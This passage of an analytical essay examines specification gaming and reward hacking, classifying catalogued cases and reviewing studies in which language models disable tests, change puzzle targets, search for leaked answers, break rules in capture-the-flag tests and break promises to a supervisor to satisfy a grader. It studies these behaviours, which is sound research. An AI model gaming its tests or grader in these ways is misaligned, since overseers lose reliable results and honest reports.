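The classification is still doubtful. The instructions required the script to train the model, so copying breaks a rule that the scoring did not enforce. The exploit also needs a finished model that the agent can access, which could be called a fault in the environment. Skipping only half the training would probably not work, because the result would differ too much from the reference copy. If the grader ran the script on new data, with no finished model to copy, the exploit would no longer work.

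### A visible reward that is wrong by design

Small artificial worlds avoid most disputes about what a grader's author meant. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted a set of grid worlds from 2017 so that language models could move around them. Some of these worlds have both a visible reward that the agent earns and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. The designers made the two differ on purpose, so an agent can exploit the visible reward without any bug in the code or the environment.

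One world, called Boat Race, rewards the agent for entering arrow tiles in the right direction around a circuit. Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning to train versions of Qwen2.5, which learned to step on and off a single arrow. This earned the two largest versions about 22 points of visible reward and almost nothing on the hidden score. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which wasn't trained on the task, completed laps and earned about 24 visible points and 48 hidden ones. There is therefore no evidence that stepping on and off one arrow earns more visible reward than completing laps.

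A hypothetical scoring scheme shows how the loop and a full lap could earn the same reward. Suppose the circuit has eight cells, four of them with arrows worth 3 points each, and every step deducts 1 point. A lap earns 12 − 8 = 4 points in eight steps. Stepping onto an arrow and off again earns 3 − 2 = 1 point in two steps. Both average half a point per step, or 25 points in 50 steps, so the loop would earn no more visible reward than a lap. The trained models probably settled on the loop because they found it first, since Çağatan and Zhao report that the models never tried a full lap.

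A second world gives better evidence of a real maximum. It has a short route through a cell where the visible score deducts points only if a supervisor is present, while the hidden score deducts them either way. When the supervisor is absent, the short route earns a higher visible score because it takes fewer steps. The largest trained model earned about 40 visible points, close to the estimated maximum, but only about 25 hidden points. The exploit is an ordinary loophole rather than an extreme, because the designers also want a short route as long as it is safe.

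### Gaming in training and in deployment

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues distinguish reward hacking during training from specification gaming in deployment. Exploits that earn reward become more common during training. A deployed model acts on a prompt, and there may be no reward.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied the training stage with an arithmetic puzzle. The model has to combine some numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it can edit both the puzzle file and the test file. It earns a reward if the test passes. The researchers separately record whether the expression solves the original puzzle.

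They first collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the test. About 1.2 per cent of these had passed by cheating. The researchers trained other models to imitate the whole set and then applied reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then cheated in more than 96 per cent of its attempts, almost always by disabling the test. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated after the same training.

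When the researchers used reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to cheat. One of these, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, usually cheated by changing the puzzle's target. If it could only make 15, for example, it could change the target to 15. Disabling the test and changing the target both exploit scoring faults. Neither can earn more than a correct solution, because every pass gets the same reward, but cheating is an easier way to pass.

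Training of this kind also seems to affect what models do later, when no reward is present. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, perhaps because much of the training involved code. Greater skill may explain part of the rise, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in a task to exploit it.

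The size of the effect varies widely. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a 56 per cent increase from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, whereas Thaman found a rate for R1-Zero that was 23 times the rate for V3. The two studies used different tasks and different reinforcement-trained versions of the model.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that models look for leaked answers even when there are none. Gui gave eight models, plus Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, 20 tasks from three large open-source projects and ran each task three times. Gui removed the solutions the projects had later adopted from their histories, blocked internet access and allowed the agents only to read files. Nearly all eight models still searched for the answer. They typically worked honestly at first, searched the project's history when they got stuck, and then searched the rest of the computer. Claude Opus 4.8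 did nothing that Gui considered cheating.

Gui calls the search a learned shortcut, acquired in training environments that leaked their answers. That is plausible, but Gui did not examine how the models were trained, and the search could also have been a reasonable gamble. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a task by itself, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the answer is somewhere on the computer. If it searches first and then falls back on its own work, it succeeds with probability

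0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.335.

A system that maximised its expected score would therefore search if searching took little effort, and so would one that searched out of habit. Convincing the models that the answer was gone would help to tell the two apart, because only habit would then explain further searching.

A deployed model receives no reward, which weakens the comparison with a literal-minded maximiser. The robot with the cauldron maximises a utility function as it acts, whereas a deployed model has a prompt and whatever tendencies its training produced. Arbital's test for an unforeseen maximum applies only if we assume that the model's objective is the score its prompt describes.

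Changing the prompt gives some evidence about that assumption, but the results conflict. In the experiment with the training script, telling o3 that it could not just copy the reference model had no effect. Warning it that cheating would lead to disqualification cut the number of runs in which it cheated from ten to three. A system that pursued only its score would respond this way, since only the warning included a penalty. But ten runs on one task cannot show that o3 pursues the score itself.

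Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, by contrast, found that gaming in their sales setting fell almost to zero when they told models not to exploit the loophole. The tool would still have counted the invalid sales, so a system that only maximised the sales total would have ignored the instruction. Similar instructions had less effect in the programming settings.

### Recognising the exploit

Unlike the boat-racing agent, which had no concept of what its designers wanted, a language model may be able to say that its behaviour is unwanted. AISI tested this with five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had to find hidden text by breaking into simulated computer systems within set rules. All five sometimes tried to break the rules. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models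 did not cheat more often, which AISI attributes to differences in training.

When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they called it wrong less than half the time. AISI suggests that some models may have misunderstood the rules. But in some runs the model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it. Thaman found an explicit justification in 72 per cent of exploits by models whose reasoning was visible. A typical justification described the shortcut as a more efficient way to do the task.

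A model that knows its behaviour is unwanted can still resemble a literal-minded maximiser. The robot with the cauldron might know that nobody wants a flooded workshop, but its utility function gives it no reason to avoid one. If a model has itself identified an exploit as cheating, ignorance cannot explain why it used the exploit.

Designers could use this knowledge by asking the model which actions are unwanted and penalising those, without having to foresee every loophole. This was impossible with the boat. But the model's judgement would be another learned proxy, with its own errors. If the model recognised fewer than half of its exploits as wrong, as in AISI's tests, the penalty would miss the rest, and training would favour them.

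## What do the classes say about the argument concerning ideal maximisers?

Only five of the 62 entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* are extreme maxima, the one class that documents edge instantiation, and four of those are doubtful. Environment faults are five times as common. The table counts each entry once and excludes cases from other catalogues, such as the 20-metre lens.

| Class | Clear | Doubtful | Total | Share of the list |
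|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme maximum | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8% |
| Ordinary loophole | 4 | 5 | 9 | 15% |
| Unproven maximum | 9 | 1 | 10 | 16% |
| Environment fault | 16 | 9 | 25 | 40% |
| Scoring fault | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8% |
| Learned-proxy error | 8 | 0 | 8 | 13% |
| All | 41 | 21 | 62 | 100% |

The class of extreme maxima would shrink to one entry, Krčah's pole vaulters, if its four doubtful entries belonged elsewhere. It would grow to seven if it included the tic-tac-toe player's distant moves and Eurisko's false claims of authorship. Counting glitches could add five more entries in which a quantity went to an extreme: the aircraft's braking force, the twitching swimmers, the soft creatures with very few cells, the Half Cheetah that ran too fast for the computer's numbers to handle, and the carbon atoms that shared a single point. The total would then be 12, still less than a fifth of the list.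 If all nine doubtful environment faults moved out of their class, 16 would remain, more than any other class has now.

These shares describe one list, not how often such failures happen in the world. People send in stories that are fun to tell, and a creature that breaks the laws of physics may make a better story than a controller that wastes water. The entries are also not independent. Karl Sims's creatures, the game-playing program PlayFun and the frozen reward models of Ibarz and colleagues account for three entries each, while the single entry on hide-and-seek covers four different behaviours. Some of the unproven maxima might also move to another class if someone measured the scores that the original accounts left out.

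### The argument in five premises

An ideal maximiser considers every available option and takes the one with the highest expected score. No such system exists, so an argument about ideal maximisers needs further premises before it applies to real systems.

| Premise | Classes that bear on it |
|---|---|
| The objectives people write or teach are proxies | Ordinary loopholes, extreme maxima and learned-proxy errors |
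| The highest-scoring solution to a proxy tends to be extreme | Extreme maxima, and to a lesser degree ordinary loopholes |
| Stronger search gets closer to that solution | Unproven maxima |
| Repairing the objective moves the maximum to another extreme | Any case with a repair and a further search |
| Advanced systems will search in this way | None directly |

If all five hold, an advanced system with a carefully written goal will produce an extreme result, and fixing each problem as it appears will not prevent the next one.

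The premise about proxies is hardly in doubt. In 14 entries, the scoring and the environment worked as their makers meant, but an unwanted behaviour still scored at least as well as the intended one. The eight learned-proxy errors extend this to objectives that people teach by example. Environment and scoring faults add little support for the premise, because they could occur even with a perfect objective.

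### How often are the maxima extreme?

Five of those 14 entries are extreme maxima, or one of five if we count only the clear cases. Neither fraction estimates how often a maximum is extreme, because nobody knows the true maximum in most of these cases. An ordinary loophole is a behaviour that scored well enough for a limited search to settle on it. Something stranger might have scored higher, or so might a mixture of odd and normal behaviour, as in the invented boat race, where the highest-scoring run circles the lagoon for a while and then finishes.

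In nearly all of the extreme cases, the optimiser could choose a size or a number that nobody had capped: the length of a pole, the height of a body, the length of a leg, the thickness of a lens, or the number of ships in a fleet. Most of the other entries offered no such choice. An agent playing an Atari game, for example, picks from at most 18 joystick and button combinations, so it has few quantities to push very far. The shortage of extreme cases therefore partly reflects how limited these environments were.

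This supports a conditional form of Russell's mechanism. Optimisers have pushed a quantity to its limit when it was unconstrained, could vary widely and raised the score as it grew. This is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's, which covers almost any objective. A system acting in the open world would have far more such quantities, including money, materials and other people's property, but we cannot tell from simulator cases what it would do with them.

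One case did involve an expensive real machine. Dharna and colleagues describe a neural network that learned to control a tokamak, a fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold hot plasma in place. The network surprised the Swiss physicists who ran the reactor by keeping the plasma stable for two seconds. But it did so partly with coils meant for a different purpose, which put mechanical strain on the equipment. Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, recalled that the physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again because they feared it would eventually break something. The objective did not include strain, much as the greenhouse grower's did not include the village well. Riedmiller gives no figures, so it is unclear whether the strain neared any limit or whether a gentler strategy would have scored just as well.

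### Does stronger search make the results worse?

Stronger search gets closer to the maximum almost by definition. The argument also needs behaviour to get worse along the way, but the ten unproven maxima suggest that it often gets better. The submarine that suffocated and the Atari agents that looped for a few points were mostly stuck, and more skill would probably have brought them closer to normal play. In the later catalogue, skill made the NetHack hallucination possible, but it also made the Minecraft glitch pointless.

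In an early systematic test, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling automated cars, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Each proxy differed from a "true" reward in one of three ways. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others measured a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed instead of travel time. One covered only part of the road network.

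Pan and colleagues then trained agents on the proxies and scored the agents on both measures. Their largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as their smallest, depending on the task. The table gives the number of proxies for which the true reward fell, and the number for which it fell suddenly at some network size. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden fall a phase transition.

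| Task | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 9 | 5 | 4 |

One of the traffic results is an extreme maximum. The agent controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp, and its proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway slightly, while large ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops, its passengers never arrive, but the other nine cars travel at 25 and the average rises to 22.5.

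The proxy measured average speed as intended, the simulator had no glitch, and stopping scored higher than merging. The ramp car's speed fell to zero, and its waiting time, which the proxy did not measure, lasted as long as the simulation. Unlike the pole vaulters' behaviour, this behaviour appeared only when the agents became more capable, as one would expect from the argument.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this case. First, Pan and colleagues chose the mismatch on purpose, so the case shows what strong search does with a flawed proxy but not how often designers write one. Second, when they compared the proxies with the true rewards over sample runs, most pairs rose and fell together, and only the average-speed proxy in this merging task had a negative correlation. The clearest extreme outcome therefore came from the proxy whose flaw a designer could most easily have caught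 with a simple check.

The study's other results are mixed. In the insulin task, the larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the patient's medical risk. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they defined the true reward as the cost to a poorer patient. They price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at 32 cents, so extra insulin saves money only if preventing a visit takes fewer than about 4,200 units. A patient who cared more about safety than money would prefer the larger network. In Riverraid, where agents were rewarded for surviving without shooting, those with larger networks scored better on the real game because a plane that survives passes more checkpoints.

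Pan and colleagues also varied other kinds of capability. Longer training on a different Riverraid proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Finer control of the cars and more accurate information about infections also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same. These last two results show that solutions that score equally well on the proxy can differ in how badly they do on the true reward, but they do not show an agent getting closer to the maximum of its proxy.

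Later tests have used language models. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) introduces four "vulnerability games", each with a built-in loophole. For example, one has a misleading metric, and another lets the model assess itself. Models trained on the games often learned to use the loopholes without being told to. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes similar behaviour emerging as models improved. However, when a loophole has been planted in a game, there is always one for a better search to find.

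Results vary more in less artificial settings. AISI found that more capable models did not cheat more often, and Gao's larger language models reached their best true score at about the same distance from their starting point as smaller ones. More capable models can reach more solutions, both good and bad, but which solution scores highest still depends on the objective.

### What happened after repairs

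The Pokémon agent that stopped to watch flowers needed only one repair. Whidden's program stored shrunken screenshots. When the current screen differed from every stored one by more than a set threshold, the program rewarded the agent and stored the new screen. This got the agent out of its first room, but outdoors the moving scenery and wandering townspeople kept producing screens that counted as new. Three townspeople who can each stand on any of 20 tiles have 8,000 possible arrangements, not counting changes in the water.

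Whidden raised the threshold, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. The repair worked because animations change the picture less than new places do. If animations change it by up to 5 units and new places by at least 40, any threshold in between separates them. A storm that changed the whole picture by 60 units would make this method fail. Dharna and colleagues suggest another remedy, giving the agent a list of the objects on screen instead of the raw image, but warn that it might then look for endless novelty among the objects.

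Two repairs in the 2026 catalogue involved automated judges. In ACES, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that named skills its code did not use, and the second copied those skills into its labels. In Rainbow Teaming, a search for prompts that would make a model give unsafe answers also found prompts that made the safety classifier mistake safe answers for unsafe ones.

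The table sets these beside repairs to cases from both catalogues.

| Case | Repair | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | A higher threshold for novelty | The agent explored the map |
| Tokamak | Removing the extra coils from the network's control | It controlled the plasma without the strain |
| Falling creatures | Letting bodies settle before measuring speed | They shuffled, crawled and hopped |
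| Robot hand | White lines to show depth | The judges could estimate depth |
| Mushrooms | Random order | Alternating no longer worked |
| ACES | Hiding the comments from the labelling model | Labels depended on the code |
| Rainbow Teaming | A judge that compares answers | The new judge was harder to fool |
| Goal classifier | Adding new failures in every round | No further exploit reported |
| Jumping creatures | Measuring the lowest block | A long pole flipped over |
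| Digital organisms | Varying the test inputs | They evaded the test at random |
| Carbon atoms | Forbidding atoms to coincide | Another impossible arrangement |
| Hide-and-seek | Walls and a penalty for leaving | Intended play, then new glitches |
| StarCraft | Closing the shield loophole | Unclear |

In eight of the 13 cases, nobody reports another exploit after the repair. In four, another exploit appeared, but only the jumping creatures are known to have gone from one extreme to another. The sample probably makes repairs look more effective than they are, because researchers usually stop looking for exploits once an agent does what they want, and seldom run a much stronger search against the repaired objective.

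Hide-and-seek is the exception, because each team's progress made the other team search harder for new strategies. After the researchers enclosed the play area, the agents spent a long time building and blocking, as the researchers had hoped, and found the remaining glitches later. That supports the idea that a repair can work for a while before agents find another exploit. But the later exploits relied on flaws in the simulated physics, even the one in which hiders pushed ramps out through the wall of the play area. None gave the hiders another way to run away, so they do not show the maximum of a repaired objective moving to a new extreme.

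The StarCraft record is unclear about the order of events. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents broke the simulator after the researchers had closed the shield loophole. But Jakob Foerster places the escape from the controlled area in the first experiments, which gave no reward for damage. The shield loophole depended on such a reward, so the escape may have come first, in which case it was not a response to the repair.

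Krakovna's point was that 50 loopholes are harder to wave away than one. A sceptic can reply that people closed most of them cheaply, often by changing a line or two. Both can be right, because finding a loophole in advance is much harder than closing one after seeing it. Suppose an objective has 50 possible loopholes and its designers have a 98 per cent chance of spotting each before training starts. Their chance of spotting all of them is

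0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

A missed loophole hardly matters in a simulator, because the experimenter can watch the failure, fix it and start again. With a tokamak, the first failure might break the machine. The list of documented cases is good evidence for caution wherever mistakes can do serious damage, but much weaker evidence that the loopholes designers miss are extremes, or that closing one creates another.

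General remedies could also make the number of loopholes less important. Potential-based shaping removes a whole family of loops at once. For language models, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic conversations to reward traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports improvements on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of reward hacking. Such training changes how a model tends to act without repairing each objective it is given, so it might help even if repairs to objectives keep failing. However, the benchmarks test for known kinds of misbehaviour, so they don't show what a much stronger search would find.

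Repairs to a reward can also have predictable effects. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measured how often a language model showed a behaviour before reinforcement learning, and how much the reward favoured that behaviour. It fitted a single learning constant on one training run and used it to predict the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. It also correctly predicted that certain changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour. This counts against the view that training always gets around a repair, at least for behaviours the model already shows.

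### Is the agent itself a maximiser?

In most of the catalogued cases, the training process, rather than the agent, searched for high-scoring behaviour. In CoastRunners, training strengthened the actions that earned points, and the boat repeated them without comparing the scores for circling and finishing. Alex Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, turns this into a general objection. It argues that reward reinforces whatever behaviour led to it, and that the trained system need not have reward as a goal or even have a concept of it.

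*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates how reinforcement works with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. If z is a trait and w is how successfully its bearer reproduces, the average trait changes in each generation by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here w̄ is the average success, and the covariance is positive when those with the trait do better than others. Suppose half of a model's answers are long. Long answers succeed 60 per cent of the time and short ones 40 per cent. If each kind of answer spreads in proportion to its success, the covariance is 0.05 and the average success is 0.5, so the share of long answers rises by 0.1, from 50 to 60 per cent, even though nobody rewarded length.

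In a small simulation with the same structure, a trait that the reward ignored rose when it was positively correlated with quality and fell when the correlation was negative. A trait that none of the available actions displayed could not change. An ideal maximiser would choose the best option even if nobody had ever tried it, but training can strengthen only what the system sometimes does. Training may therefore not find a very strange solution, however well it would score, unless exploration or a series of small changes leads to it.

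Turner's objection does not rule out edge instantiation, since a selection process can reach an extreme without any agent that wants one. Krčah's creatures had no goals, but they still evolved long poles. The objection does matter for what happens after training, because an agent that gains new options might look for a new extreme if it pursues the score, but will not if it merely repeats what worked.

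There is now evidence that some language models track the score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader changes its behaviour. They accept that a model can earn high reward without representing reward. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. None of the documents described how AI models respond, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

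Højmark and colleagues used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Before it had seen any documents, the late version broke its promise at a rate close to 87 per cent, so most of the effect came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. That belief made the model honest even though its documents described leaders who wanted the opposite.

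To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different target (a grader, users or OpenAI's leaders). The method identified the right target each time. They also tested a version that had learned to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

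More varied training may encourage this. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training reinforces a motive more often if that motive applies in every context. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate after training even if it was very unlikely at the start.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either by a trick that works only there or by working out what the grader rewards, which works everywhere. At first, each trick is 1,000 times as common as the general approach. Each update that reinforces an approach multiplies its weight by 1.01. If all 1,000 updates take place in one environment, the trick stays 1,000 times as common. If the updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each trick grows by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. The general approach is reinforced in all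 ten, so it grows by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and ends up nearly eight times as common as any one trick.

The calculation would favour any widely useful skill. A comment on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic is also useful in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. So a variety of environments alone doesn't show that a model will come to pursue its score.

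A model that tracks its grader on one kind of task also does not necessarily do so everywhere. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude in the worst environments they could find. The model hacked and cheated on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the normal model elsewhere. For example, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that a grader would score its answer and made the grader clearly visible. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misbehaviour as somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to the pursuit of good scores.

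These results weaken Turner's objection for language models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, but they do not show that such models are ideal maximisers. The promise task offered two actions, neither of them extreme. A model could be strongly disposed to satisfy its grader and still stop once it had passed.

### What could count against the argument?

Yudkowsky expected early cases to be mild and easy to patch, and the serious ones to appear only when systems can search much more widely. The record of cheap repairs is therefore compatible with his argument. It is equally compatible with the view that repairs will go on working. Suppose the chance of seeing such a record is 90 per cent if the argument is right and 95 per cent if it is wrong. Someone who started at even odds should then move from 50 per cent to

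0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95) ≈ 49 per cent.

Defenders of the argument cannot count the catalogued loopholes as confirmation while dismissing the successful repairs as premature. Both come from weak systems, so if we can learn little about strong systems from weak ones, neither the loopholes nor the repairs are much evidence.

A delayed onset is a real possibility, though. Pan's merging agents showed one on a small scale, since tests on small networks would have given little warning that larger networks would stop cars on the ramp. Pan and colleagues tried to detect such agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. They tested three detectors on five tasks, and each detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50.

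A repaired objective that kept producing normal behaviour as the search against it became much stronger would count against the argument. Repairs did keep up with the agents in the alternating training of Singh's goal classifier and in the Atari experiments with continuing feedback, but this is weak evidence because those agents were not very capable. A set of objectives written in good faith whose best solutions, calculated exactly, were moderate would also count against the argument. For either test to be fair, defenders of the argument would have to specify beforehand how strong a search, or how wide a range of options, should be enough to produce the extremes.
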